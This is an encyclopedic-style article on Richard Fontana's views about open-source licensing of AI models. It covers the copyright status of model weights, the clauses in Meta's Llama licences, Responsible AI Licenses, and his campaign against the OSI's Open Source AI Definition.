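# Richard Fontana on Open-Source Licensing of AI Models and the Open Source AI Definition

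## Richard Fontana and the rules of open-source licensing

Richard Fontana is a lawyer who specialises in open-source software, which anyone may run, study, change and pass on because its licence gives everyone permission in advance. He co-wrote version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3) and served for six years on the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the US nonprofit that maintains the definition of "open source" and approves licences under it. Since 2023 he has taken part in a dispute about AI models. Many developers call their models "open source" although they release them on terms, or in a form, that the definition for software may not cover. His arguments start from the rules for ordinary programs.

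### Career

Fontana has a law degree from the University of Michigan and a master's degree in computer science from Yale. He worked at an intellectual property firm before he became counsel at the Software Freedom Law Center (SFLC), which gives legal help to free-software projects. His principal client there was the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL. When Red Hat, a company that sells Linux-based software to businesses, hired him in 2008, it announced that he had represented the FSF throughout the drafting of GPLv3. According to the FSF's *FSF Releases the GNU General Public License, Version 3* (2007), the foundation published four drafts in eighteen months and received thousands of public comments before it released the final text on 29 June 2007. Red Hat Research Quarterly's *Richard Fontana*, a short biography, lists him as one of GPLv3's three principal authors.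 *Richard Fontana*, a speaker page from FOSDEM, the free-software conference in Brussels, lists the other two as Richard Stallman, founder of the FSF, and Eben Moglen, founding director of the SFLC.

He has worked with Red Hat since February 2008, with one break. His *Individual Member Profile* at OpenStack, a cloud-software project, lists him at Hewlett-Packard from September 2014 to February 2015. Older biographies call him Senior Commercial Counsel. By February 2025 he was Principal Commercial Counsel, according to FOSDEM's *Richard Fontana* (2025). IBM, which owns Red Hat, absorbed the company's legal department early in 2026, as Brockmeier (2026) noted in *The exploitation paradox in open source*, on the Linux news site LWN. Fontana now works for IBM "supporting Red Hat", according to FOSDEM's *Richard Fontana* (2026), which gives no job title.

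The OSI's individual members elected Fontana to its board in August 2013. He was the first director they had chosen, and he served until 2019. In *Richard Fontana*, his 2014 re-election statement, he argued that legislatures and courts had offered little useful guidance, which left the OSI with a critical part in building the legal framework for open source. He also wanted the OSI to guard against "open-washing", the dilution of what "open source" means. In a later candidate statement, also titled *Richard Fontana*, he said that while on the board he "largely oversaw the license review process", in which the OSI checks proposed licences against its definition. The OSI also published revised approval criteria in that period, which he lists among his reforms.

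### How an open-source licence works

*A Legal Issues Primer for Open Source and Free Software Projects* (Fontana, Kuhn and colleagues, 2008), a guide by eight SFLC authors, explains that copyright arises the moment a programmer saves code to a file. From then on, others need the copyright holder's permission to copy, change or distribute the code, and a licence is that permission. Some licences grant it to everyone unconditionally, while others grant it only to people who meet certain conditions. Someone who ignores the conditions has no permission, so their copying is infringement, and the holder can sue for damages or ask a court to stop it.

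The conditions therefore depend on copyright. If a work has none, people need no permission to copy it, and its author cannot use a licence of this type to impose conditions on them. A contract might do so, but only for those who agreed to it. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) defines "the Program" it covers as "any copyrightable work licensed under this License". This limit hardly matters for software, since nearly all code has copyright, but it matters a good deal for the weights of an AI model (the numbers it learns in training), because their copyright status is uncertain.

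Open-source licences fall into two broad families, permissive and copyleft, which differ in what they require of a company that improves someone else's code and sells the result. Under a permissive licence, such as the three-clause BSD licence, the company must do little more than keep the copyright notice and warranty disclaimer and avoid using the author's name to promote the product. It may sell the improved program as a closed product and keep its changes secret. Under GPLv3, a copyleft licence, the company may still charge whatever it likes, but it must license the whole modified work under GPLv3 to anyone who receives a copy, and it must supply the source code. Fontana and colleagues describe permissive licences as guaranteeing their permissions only for the first generation of the software, while copyleft extends the guarantee to later generations.

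The GPL's obligation to share source code begins when someone distributes a copy of the program. A company that modifies a GPL program and runs it on its own servers, for customers who use it over the internet, is not distributing it and does not have to share the source. Fontana called this the "Software-as-a-Service loophole" in a talk in Ghent on 2 February 2026, in which he was not speaking for Red Hat or IBM. The FSF had responded with the Affero GPL, a variant that also requires anyone who offers a modified program over a network to provide its source. According to Brockmeier's report, Fontana told the audience that he thought the Affero GPL was well-intended but was not sure it was well-designed for its purpose, and that businesses often use it for dual licensing instead. In dual licensing, a company that owns all the copyright in a program offers it to the public under a copyleft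 licence, whose terms do not bind the company itself, and also sells a proprietary version.

In the abstract for his talk, Fontana (2026) generalised from such cases, writing that ideals meant to maximise liberty "inevitably create new leverage points". In the talk itself he called licences "very brittle tools" that were effective for the limited job they had in the 1980s and 1990s. This is an unusual view for someone who helped write the GPL, but he still writes licences. In *What's next?*, Fontana and Kuhn (2025) relaunched copyleft-next, a copyleft licence that Fontana had begun in 2012 as a hobby. He edits it with Bradley Kuhn, a copyleft specialist at the nonprofit Software Freedom Conservancy, and both do so in a personal capacity. They wrote that they love the existing GPL versions and had also learned from "what was done wrong" in drafting GPLv3. The 2008 primer advises most projects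 against writing their own licence, calling the urge to do so "a good sign that you might need to reconsider your approach".

### The Open Source Definition

A licence must meet ten criteria to count as open source. The OSI adapted them from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-built Linux system, and publishes them as *The Open Source Definition* (2006), or OSD. The current version, 1.9, dates from March 2007. Four of the ten criteria are relevant to AI models.

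Point 2 requires that the program include its source code, or that people can get the source easily and cheaply. Point 3 requires the licence to let people modify the program and distribute their modifications under the original terms. It does not require them to use those terms, so both permissive and copyleft licences qualify. Point 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group. Point 6 forbids restrictions on a "field of endeavor", and the OSI's two examples are bans on business use and on genetic research.

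Point 2 requires the developer to provide the source code, while the other nine points concern the terms on which people receive the software. If a company publishes a compiled program under an OSI-approved permissive licence but withholds the source code, the program does not meet the definition. Whether a release is open source therefore depends on both its licence and what comes with it.

The OSI comments on each criterion in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), in notes that are not part of the definition. Under point 5, it explains that a licence may warn users that export controls exist and that they must obey them, but may not include those restrictions in its own terms. Under point 6, it says the main aim was to stop licences from excluding commercial users. The criteria themselves are broader than that aim and make no exception for good causes, so a ban on use in weapons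 research fails point 6 just as a ban on use by competitors does.

In his Ghent talk, Fontana discussed source-available licences, under which a company publishes its code but restricts how others may use it, typically to keep cloud providers from selling a rival service. His example was HashiCorp, an infrastructure software company that replaced its open-source licence with one that, in his summary, lets people use the code "but not in production" and becomes an open-source licence after some years. He objected that such licences exploit public confusion about the word "open".

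He was gentler with "ethical source" licences, which forbid harmful uses, such as those that violate human rights. A forerunner is the JSON licence of 2002, which is permissive except for a clause that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". On his slide, Fontana called the ethical licences "principled, but misdirected". He said that developers see people do harm with their software and, since they cannot write laws, use the one legal instrument they know. He noted that these licences conflict with the accepted definitions because they discriminate between uses. Brockmeier added that enforcing them would be difficult, if not impossible, which Fontana did not say explicitly.

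### What counts as source code

Both copyleft and point 2 of the OSD depend on distinguishing source code from other forms of a program. The Free Software Foundation defines source code in GPLv3 as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it" and calls any other form "object code". The OSI similarly requires source code to be the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program.

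A shop's till might run a program with a line of text that multiplies each price by 1.20 to add a 20% tax. Another program, the compiler, translates the text into a file of numeric instructions that the processor can carry out. If the tax rises to 21%, a programmer with the text changes one number and compiles it again. Somebody with only the compiled file has to find which of its many thousands of bytes hold the rate, without the names and comments that explained the original. Reverse engineers can do this, but the test is about preference, and no programmer with both files would choose to edit the compiled one, so only the text passes.

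The OSD rules out deliberately scrambled code and intermediate forms, such as the output of a tool that rewrites the source before compiling, even if they are readable text. Under GPLv3, anyone who distributes a compiled program must also provide its "Corresponding Source", which means all the source code needed to generate, install, run and modify the program, including the scripts that control those steps. This excludes general-purpose tools and anything that users can regenerate automatically from the rest of the source. If the program is available for download, the source must be available in an equivalent way at no further charge.

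For ordinary software, then, programmers edit the source code and also build the working program from it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary entry *Source code* (2025) describes source code as the preferred form for modification, which a build process converts into object code. Because the same files serve both purposes, the drafters of the GPL didn't need to decide which one mattered more.

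### The parts of an AI release

Developers create an AI model by writing a program that processes a large body of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights until its outputs improve. They don't write out the model's behaviour line by line. A release may contain any or all of the following parts.

| Part | What it is | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text, images or other material from which the model learns | Inspect it, filter it, or train a model on it, given code and enough computing power |
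| Training code | The software that prepares the data and adjusts the weights | Read and change the method, or run it on other data |
| Model weights | The numbers that result from training | Run the model, or fine-tune it, that is, train it further on a smaller set of data |
| Code to run the model | The software that loads the weights and turns an input into an output | Use the model, or build it into another program |

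Developers often publish a model's weights and the code to run them, but not the training data. A model is open-weight if people can download its weights, whatever its licence and whatever else the developer has released.

The two pieces of code in the table are ordinary software, and the GPL's test applies to them as usual. But their licence does not automatically extend to the weights, which are the output of the training code. Under GPLv3, a program's output falls under the licence only if the output's own content makes it a covered work.

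The weights are harder to classify. Like the compiled till program, they are numbers that an automatic process has produced from something else, and a person can learn little by reading them. Yet people modify models by starting from the weights. Fine-tuning a model to answer in legal Danish, for example, takes far less data and computing power than training it again, and even someone who had all the training data would usually prefer to start from the weights. Other changes require the training data. A developer who wants a model that never learned from a certain collection of books has to remove those books from the data and retrain.

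A program's source code is both what people edit and what the program is built from, but in an AI release these can be different things. People often edit the weights, which are themselves produced from the training data and training code. Which form is "preferred" depends on the change somebody wants to make and the computers they can afford, and GPLv3's definition has no rule for choosing between people with different needs. According to Brockmeier's paraphrase of his 2026 talk, Fontana treated the training data as the source code that publishers of "open" models leave out.

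## 2023: Model weights, Llama and licences that restrict use

In August 2023 Fontana and Sanjay Arora, a machine-learning specialist at Red Hat, published an article on generative AI in the company's magazine, Red Hat Research Quarterly. The first half explains how language models work. The second discusses whether copyright covers the models, mostly under US law, and what that means for open-source licences. Both men signed the whole article, so its legal arguments are Arora's as well as Fontana's. They did not present these arguments as Red Hat's official position.

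### Whether weights have copyright

Copyright protects original, creative expression, but not ideas or bare information. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a publisher was free to copy listings from a telephone company's directory. The court also rejected the older "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which hard work alone could earn protection.

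Arora and Fontana thought it unlikely that model weights could have copyright under current US law, though no court had yet addressed the question. They accepted that numbers can carry protected expression. Copyright covers a digital photograph, for example, because the numbers in the file encode a picture that somebody composed. But they argued that weights are not an encoding of that kind, because the training program sets their values by reducing the model's errors, and nobody picks them to express something. If they are right, a developer who publishes weights has no copyright to license, and the conditions in a copyright licence should have no effect. Arora and Fontana added that "alternative legal machinery" might achieve the same result as such a licence.

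Arora and Fontana argue that the effort and expense of training a large model have no bearing on copyright, though engineers may feel that they should. They cite *Feist* and *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which Oracle had stressed the work that went into designing part of the Java programming language. *Google v. Oracle* is weaker support, because the Supreme Court decided it on fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and only assumed that the Java material was copyrightable.

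Under *Feist*, copyright can protect a compilation of facts if somebody selected or arranged the facts with a little creativity. Developers could argue that model weights qualify because they reflect the developers' choices of training data, architecture and training settings. But copyright in a compilation covers only the creative selection or arrangement, and nobody selects or arranges the individual weights.

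### Court rulings since 2023

American decisions on human authorship have since strengthened the argument. Courts in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register works that machines alone had generated, and by March 2026 the Supreme Court had declined to hear a challenge, according to the encyclopaedia article *Artificial intelligence and copyright*. The Copyright Office also issued a report in January 2025 on how much human authorship a work needs to be protected, according to *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. All of this concerns what AI systems produce, such as pictures and text, and no US court appears to have ruled on weights. A developer could reply that its engineers use training as a tool, so the weights have human authors.

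European courts have considered a different question: whether a model's weights contain copies of other people's works. GEMA, a German music-rights society, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that its models reproduced in response to prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and so contained copies of them. The High Court in London rejected a similar claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes image generators. The two rulings may conflict less than The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests by calling them directly contradictory. According to the summary in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), the London court wanted proof that the model had stored a copy, and Getty had no evidence of one. The Getty case was on appeal in February 2026. On 31 July 2026 the Munich court issued a preliminary ruling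 in another GEMA case, against the music generator Suno. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies* (2026) took that ruling as a warning that a model file can itself be a copyright risk.

The Munich court's reasoning undercuts Arora and Fontana's claim that weights do not encode expressive content, since in the court's view some do. But the rights in the lyrics belong to songwriters and publishers, so a developer such as OpenAI could not use them to impose terms on anybody.

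### Contracts, database rights and trade secrets

The most obvious alternative to copyright is contract. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), anyone who clicks "I Accept", or who uses or distributes the model, agrees to be bound, and California law governs the agreement. The licence grants permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights", wording that does not depend on copyright. If a company clicks "I Accept" and then breaks the terms, Meta could sue it for breach of contract whether or not copyright protects the weights.

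A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it is weaker once the weights start to circulate. If a licensee gives the weights to someone who never clicked to accept the licence, Meta must persuade a court that this person accepted the terms by using the files. US copyright law can also override contract claims that merely recreate copyright protection.

In the EU and the UK, database rights protect a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data, even when the result is not creative, so the creativity requirement in *Feist* would not be an obstacle. But the law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing apart from the others. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that money spent on creating data, rather than collecting it, does not count as such an investment, and training creates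 the weights. Trade-secret law does not suit open-weight models any better, because it protects only what the owner keeps secret.

Some lawyers now draft licences to allow for this uncertainty. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation, an industry body that hosts open-source projects, released version 1.1 of OpenMDW, a permissive licence for models. It grants copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights together, so recipients have permission whichever rights turn out to apply. Michael Dolan, who leads the foundation's legal work, said in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that a weights file is "basically data" and contains no copyrightable works. The foundation's AI arm, LF AI & Data, recommends open data licences for weights when a developer licenses each component separately.

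Fontana told TechTarget that he saw no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW over a standard open-source licence such as Apache 2.0, which is also permissive. He pointed to a clause in OpenMDW that ends a recipient's rights if they sue over copyright in the model materials. He said some developers who object to their code being used as training data may think this goes too far.

A preference for Apache 2.0 is compatible with the 2023 argument. A permissive licence mainly gives permission, and if the recipient did not need it, nobody is worse off. Copyleft, however, depends on conditions. If weights have no copyright, a developer who releases them under the GPL cannot require others to share their fine-tuned versions, and a developer who uses a Creative Commons attribution licence cannot require credit. Arora and Fontana directed their argument at licences that restrict use, but it also weakens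 these conditions.

### Llama's licence, clause by clause

Arora and Fontana also objected in the article that some organisations were describing models as "open source" while publishing them under licences that banned commercial use, or any use besides research. This objection applies whether or not weights have copyright, because a developer who forbids commercial use is not offering open-source terms, even if no court would enforce the ban. They named no company. Meta had released Llama 2 in July 2023 and called it open source, but its licence allowed most commercial use, so it was a less clear-cut case than the ones they described.

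Fontana does not appear to have publicly analysed Llama's licence by name. The OSI did so in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, which applies points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition. These forbid discrimination against people or groups and against fields of endeavour. Meta has since changed some of the licence's terms.

| Clause | Llama versions | Point of the definition at issue |
|---|---|---|
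| Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission | 2 to 4 | 5 |
| Acceptable-use policy | 2 to 4 | 6 |
| Ban on using outputs to train other AI models | 2 and 3 | 6 |
| Models trained on outputs must have "Llama" at the start of their name | 3.1 to 4 | Neither directly |
| No rights in multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU | 3.2, 3.3 and 4 | 5 |

The first clause applies to any company whose products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. For Llama 2, that month was June 2023 (Fortune, 2023). A company over the limit must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion". Because Meta fixes the count at release, a start-up that later grows past 700 million users keeps its rights in that version. The clause therefore affects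 only a few very large companies, but point 5 does not allow discrimination against a group because it is small or rich. The OSI said it questioned only Meta's use of the term "open source", not its wish to limit competitors' use of Llama. Karen Sandler, a lawyer who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, also told The Register that the user limit made the licence "non-free and not open source" (*Metas Llama 2 is not open source*, 2023).

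The licence makes the acceptable-use policy binding, and the policy's list of forbidden purposes includes operating critical infrastructure. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electricity supplier in the city of Burlington, which may not use Llama to help manage the grid. The OSI objected that such uses might greatly benefit society and that nobody can know in advance which will. It also criticised the apparently harmless requirement to obey the law, because laws differ between countries and may be unjust. The Llama 3.2 licence expressly includes trade-control laws in that requirement, which the OSI's notes on point 5 do not allow.

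Meta has loosened its limits on the use of Llama's outputs. Meta (2023) forbade users to improve any other large language model with Llama 2 or its output. The OSI did not discuss this clause, but it prohibits a whole line of work, so it seems to fail point 6 as well. From Llama 3.1 onwards, developers may train other models on Llama's outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name when they distribute it. Meta acknowledges that such a model might not be based on Llama or contain any part of it. Even if Llama's weights had copyright, a copyright licence would be hard to apply to such a model, so Meta would probably have to enforce the naming rule as a contract.

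Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* excludes individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their main place of business there, but only from using its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Those individuals and companies may still use products that contain the models, and an American company may have its European staff work with them. The OSI described the exclusion more broadly in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, writing that the newer licences exclude anyone in the EU from using the model. Meta attributed the exclusion to "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act, according to The Decoder. Even the narrower exclusion discriminates against a group of people, which point 5 forbids.

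### Meta's defence and its newest models

Meta does not answer yes or no to the question in its FAQ of whether Llama models are open source. It says they come under a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse. Joelle Pineau, who then led AI research at Meta, argued more generally in an October 2023 interview, reproduced in techyes' *Meta generative ai models open source* (2023), that AI models carry more risks than ordinary software and that licences should evolve to suit them. She added that she was not a lawyer. Her argument could justify an acceptable-use policy, but it does not explain the 700-million-user clause, which depends on a company's size and would not affect a small but reckless developer.

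Meta has since used two different licences. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, according to the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026). *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, calling this a "true open source licence". She added that the model was not fully open source, because Meta had released the weights without the training data and other components.

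Meta went back to a licence of its own for the much larger Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), published in October, says that the model's "limited commercial terms" let many developers use it for free. If the terms depend on who the developer is, they fail point 5 just as Llama's do. Meta does at least call this model "open-weight".

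### Responsible AI Licenses

Meta wrote its restrictions for its own models, but any developer can adopt one of the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), a family of licences that forbid harmful uses. A well-known example, the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, accompanied the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It lets people copy, modify and sell the model, but an attachment lists prohibited uses, including "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation".

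Suppose a start-up fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on medical scans and supplies the result to a clinic. The start-up may write its own licence for its version, but that licence must include the same use restrictions in enforceable form, and the start-up must notify the clinic of them. Under those restrictions, the clinic may not use the model to interpret a patient's results. If the clinic passes the model on, it must impose the same restrictions on the recipient. This resembles copyleft, except that recipients inherit a list of prohibitions instead of a duty to share source code.

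Arora and Fontana object that RAIL licences do not meet the Open Source Definition, because a ban on medical advice restricts a field of endeavour. They suspect that some RAIL supporters would like the definition relaxed. They also object that the restrictions centre on the weights, whose copyright protection they call "dubious". In the example, if copyright covers the weights, the original developer could sue the clinic for using the model without permission, even if the start-up left the restrictions out of its licence. If copyright does not cover them, the developer may have a contract claim against the start-up but none against the clinic.

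RAIL's drafters have a good answer to the first objection, because BigScience, the research collaboration that wrote an early RAIL licence for its language model BLOOM, stated that the licence was not open source by the OSI's definition. Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and colleagues argued in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022) that ethical guidelines can help to set norms but are hard to enforce, whereas a licence can make conditions on use legally binding.

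Their position on copyright is weaker. The Stable Diffusion licence is an agreement between the developer and the user, so a developer could enforce it as a contract against someone who accepted it, but enforcing it against later recipients remains a problem. Still, a restriction may influence people who never test it in court. Fontana's remarks to TechTarget in 2026 suggest that companies take such terms seriously. He said that bespoke model licences often contain elaborate limits on use, some well meant, that are "difficult to interpret", and that this creates a legal risk that real open-source licences do not. A clause that the developer could never have enforced may therefore deter cautious companies from using a model, but not careless ones.

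### Disclosure as a social norm

Contractor and colleagues turned to licences because norms are hard to enforce, but Arora and Fontana wanted to rely more on norms. They wrote that "we should be skeptical about making copyright licensing do more than it should", and credited the point to Luis Villa, another open-source lawyer. Villa had said that the open-source movement for years treated licences as the only acceptable way to govern behaviour, and might have avoided some of its current arguments if it had also valued codes of conduct. Arora and Fontana worried that people would misjudge what they could license and sign agreements that no court would enforce.

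As an example of a possible norm, they suggested that developers might come to expect one another to publish their training data, or at least information about it, even where no licence requires this. They saw an early sign in model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model and its limits. Developers have been slow to publish the data itself. TechTarget reported that Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and that, of the 40 that were not closed, none qualified as open-source AI, with or without open data.

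## 2024 to 2025: The Open Source AI Definition and the campaign to repeal it

While Arora and Fontana hoped that developers would come to expect training data from one another, the OSI set out to write a rule. Point 2 of the Open Source Definition requires source code, and the OSI had to decide what that meant for an AI model. It answered on 28 October 2024 with version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). Within months Fontana was running for the OSI's board, mainly to have the OSAID repealed.

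### Drafting to a deadline

The OSI began studying the question in 2022. It first planned to draft the definition during 2024, in a process like the one that produced GPLv3, and to finish in 2025. According to the OSI's final report on the process, the groups it consulted all thought this was too slow. They feared that "open source AI" would lose any clear meaning, or that EU regulators would define it without them. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also wanted the definition to come with examples of existing AI systems that met it.

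Early in 2024, more than 50 volunteers worked in four groups, each of which studied one system and voted on which components people needed to use, study, modify and share it. The training code and weights came out as "required", but the training data only as "maybe required". The OSI chose to require only the components ranked above "maybe", a cutoff it described as arbitrary, to test whether a definition that didn't require training data would admit models that were clearly not open source, such as Llama. It also wanted the definition to include Pythia, a research model whose training data faced a legal challenge in the US.

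Volunteers then reviewed 13 systems, although most could not find enough documentation to finish. Pythia and four other models or model families passed. BLOOM and two others would have passed with a different licence, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. These results were roughly what the OSI had hoped for, but they do not establish that people can modify the models that passed as freely as they can modify open-source software. Kuhn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, objected to the method itself. He thought the OSI was wrong to rule out a definition that no existing system could meet.

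### What version 1.0 requires

Under the OSI's definition, the developer must release the weights on OSI-approved terms and the complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it under OSI-approved licences. The developer does not have to release the training data itself, but must provide "data information", a description detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This description must explain where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it.

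In *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the OSI divides training data into four classes.

| Class of data | What the developer must do, according to the OSI's FAQ |
|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy it and pass it on | Share it |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Say where to find it |
| Obtainable: others can get it, perhaps for a fee | Say where to get it |
| Unshareable: for example, patient records | Describe it in detail |

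The definition is looser about open data than the FAQ is. It requires the developer only to list publicly available data and where to obtain it, not to share any.

The OSI also left open whether copyright applies to weights at all, a question Arora and Fontana had raised in 2023. The OSAID does not require a licence for weights, since they "may be free by their nature". Under the FAQ, an explicit assurance that they are freely available to everyone is enough.

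The OSI's reasons for not requiring the data are mostly legal. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patient records but not to publish them. Copyright law in some countries lets developers train on a text without letting them redistribute it, and a book that is out of copyright in one country may still be protected in another. The OSI argued that requiring all the data would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche. With data information, a second hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients and train a comparable model, but it could not search the first hospital's records for the errors that made the original model misread certain scans.

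### Applying the source-code test to weights

The GPL defines source code as the form that people prefer to modify, and for most changes to an AI model that form is the weights.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model with less computation, is a good example. A language model stores its weights in large grids called matrices. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning can change every one. LoRA keeps these weights fixed during training and trains two thin matrices instead, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, where 8 is the "rank" of the update. Multiplying the two produces a matrix of corrections of the original size, which the developer adds to the original weights. The developer trains only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 of the number in the original matrix.

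Those 65,536 numbers are corrections to one particular set of weights and are useless without it, so someone with only the training data would first have to repeat the original training.

Other tasks require the training data itself. If an auditor suspects that a model did well on a medical exam because the questions were in its training data, the auditor needs to search that data. Knowing only that the developer used web pages collected up to 2023, the auditor cannot tell whether the exam was on one of them. Similarly, someone who wants to remove a book's influence but has only the weights can fine-tune the model to stop repeating the book, but cannot easily show that the book no longer affects the model's answers.

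The OSAID does allow some of this. If all the data is public, an outsider can download it from the listed sources, leave out the book and retrain with the published code. This doesn't work if pages have disappeared from the web, which the OSI acknowledges can happen, or if much of the data was private.

The OSI also argues in its FAQ that training data is not source code because models acquire their abilities in ways that their makers often cannot predict or explain. This argument is weak because the test is what people would choose to edit, and a programmer may prefer to edit a file without being able to predict the result. The observation that most people start from the weights supports the OSI's position much better, though it does not help the auditor.

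### Fontana's remarks and Red Hat's threshold

Fontana spoke about the problem on a panel at the Linux Foundation's member summit in November 2024. Vaughan-Nichols, in *Red Hat's take on open-source AI*, quotes him as saying the AI counterpart of source code was "not clear". Fontana said some people believed training data had to be open, but that this was "highly impractical" for large language models. He added that this suggested open-source AI "may be a utopian aim at this stage".

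Vaughan-Nichols also reports his concern that developers who disclose their training data in detail expose themselves to lawsuits. That concern applies to the OSAID's data information requirement too, because copyright holders could use a complete list of sources to find out who had trained on their work.

Fontana may have meant that a definition should not require training data. This fits his remark in the same article that the Open Source Definition worked because it set "a floor, not a ceiling", and that AI definitions should deal with licensing first. Or he may have meant that training data is part of the source, so most large language models cannot be open source yet. The word "utopian" suggests the second reading, as does his 2026 talk in Ghent, where he reportedly treated training data as the missing source code. It is unclear from the quoted remarks which he meant. Fontana was also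 on a FOSDEM panel called "When is an AI system free/open?" on 1 February 2025, but no published report appears to quote him.

Fontana's employer, Red Hat, was more definite. Early in 2025 its chief technology officer, Chris Wright, said the company's minimum threshold for open-source AI was open-source-licensed weights combined with open-source software. He argued that training data alone is not the preferred form for modification, because there is so much of it and any one item has only a tenuous connection to the model's behaviour. He added that most people who improve models work from the weights. Wright called the threshold a starting point and said it was not an attempt at a formal definition.

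Red Hat asks for much less than the OSI does. Mixtral failed the OSI's review, but its developer had released the weights under Apache 2.0, so the model would probably meet Red Hat's threshold. The threshold also suits Red Hat's business, because it sells products that include Granite, a family of openly licensed models from its parent IBM. Fontana does not appear to have publicly endorsed the threshold as his own view.

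### The case for repeal

Fontana and Kuhn ran for the OSI's board in early 2025 on a joint platform. They wanted the OSI to repeal the OSAID, review licences it had already approved, welcome directors who use free software for their OSI work, and remove what Kuhn's candidate page calls a "code of silence" from the agreement that directors sign. Fontana considered repeal the most important of these goals and said it was why he ran.

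He restated that part of the platform in *What do you think of the Open Source AI Definition?*, a thread on the OSI's forum. The two candidates commended the OSI for taking up the subject, but thought it had "acted too quickly to impose an overly ambitious policy compromise". They thought the OSAID had caused a rift among free-software developers and damaged the OSI's reputation, and they saw no sign that it had influenced AI developers or regulators for the better. They were willing to let the OSI keep the contents as non-binding, preliminary recommendations, but wanted perhaps 5 or 10 years of study before it adopted a formal definition.

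Fontana then gave his own reasons. He thought the OSI had taken on "the most difficult FOSS [free and open-source software] policy issue of our time", what counts as the AI equivalent of source code, when it could have taken on an easier one. Almost everyone in the field agreed that licences discriminating against certain users or uses fail points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition, and companies were releasing "open source" models under such licences. The OSI could tell regulators on that ground alone that Llama was not open source, without deciding what a developer must release.

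Fontana did not think the OSI could fix the OSAID by amending it. He called it too complex and impractical, and said it was an attempt to bridge "irreconcilable views" with a solution that satisfied almost nobody. He also found it unclear how much of the training pipeline a developer must open. He doubted whether the models on the OSI's list complied.

Another participant asked whether, without the OSAID, the OSI would have to accept a model as open source if its developer released only the weights and the code to run it, all under a proper open-source licence. Fontana replied that the OSI had never said a licence was enough. He conceded that the OSAID put the OSI in a stronger position to object, at least in theory, but said the OSI was not publicly using that position. He still preferred having no OSAID in 2025, even if people had to temporarily tolerate uses of "open source AI" that might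 later be seen as wrong.

This answer depends a good deal on his claim that the OSAID had had "zero impact" on companies. One forum member, who gives talks on the definition in Japan, disagreed. He wrote that Japanese companies releasing models under the MIT or Apache licences now rarely called them open source and instead just named the licence. This is one person's impression, but such an effect would contradict Fontana's claim. Others pointed to endorsements from universities.

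Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, was closer to Fontana's view when he looked back on the OSAID's first year. He told FOSS Force (2025) that the OSI had hoped to reduce openwashing, but that openwashing was still the problem and most AI vendors did not accept the OSI's authority. His remarks are good evidence that the OSAID had not solved openwashing, though it may still have influenced some companies.

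Fontana's rivals defended the definition and its timing. Carlo Piana, a director seeking re-election, wrote in *A Vision for OSI's Future* (2025) that opportunistic companies would have diluted the term if the OSI had waited, and that laws such as the EU's AI Act made a definition urgent. McCoy Smith, who was running against Fontana for the individual members' seat, denied that the OSI had rushed, saying that its staff had travelled the world collecting comments. Another candidate proposed two versions of the definition, a "Lesser OSAID" with the current rules and a stricter one that required full access to the training data.

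Fontana could answer Piana about Llama, because its licence fails the older definition. He had less to offer a regulator assessing a model released under Apache 2.0 whose developer reveals nothing about its training. The OSAID excludes that model, while under Fontana's plan the OSI would have had no formal position on it for years.

### Whether Fontana and Kuhn agree

Kuhn's main complaint in October 2024 was that the OSAID's requirements on training data were too weak for the public to reproduce the process that created a model. He believed that publicly available, freely licensed training data was "the ideal and preferred form for modification". A month later Fontana called a requirement for open data highly impractical, at least for large language models.

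Kuhn was unsure too, so the two were closer than this suggests. He wrote that he did not know whether open training data was the only way to respect users' rights, that there might be room for compromise, and that finding a reasonable answer would take at least a decade. He had already proposed reissuing the OSAID as recommendations. The platform is consistent with both men's views because its only claim is that the OSI should not have decided yet.

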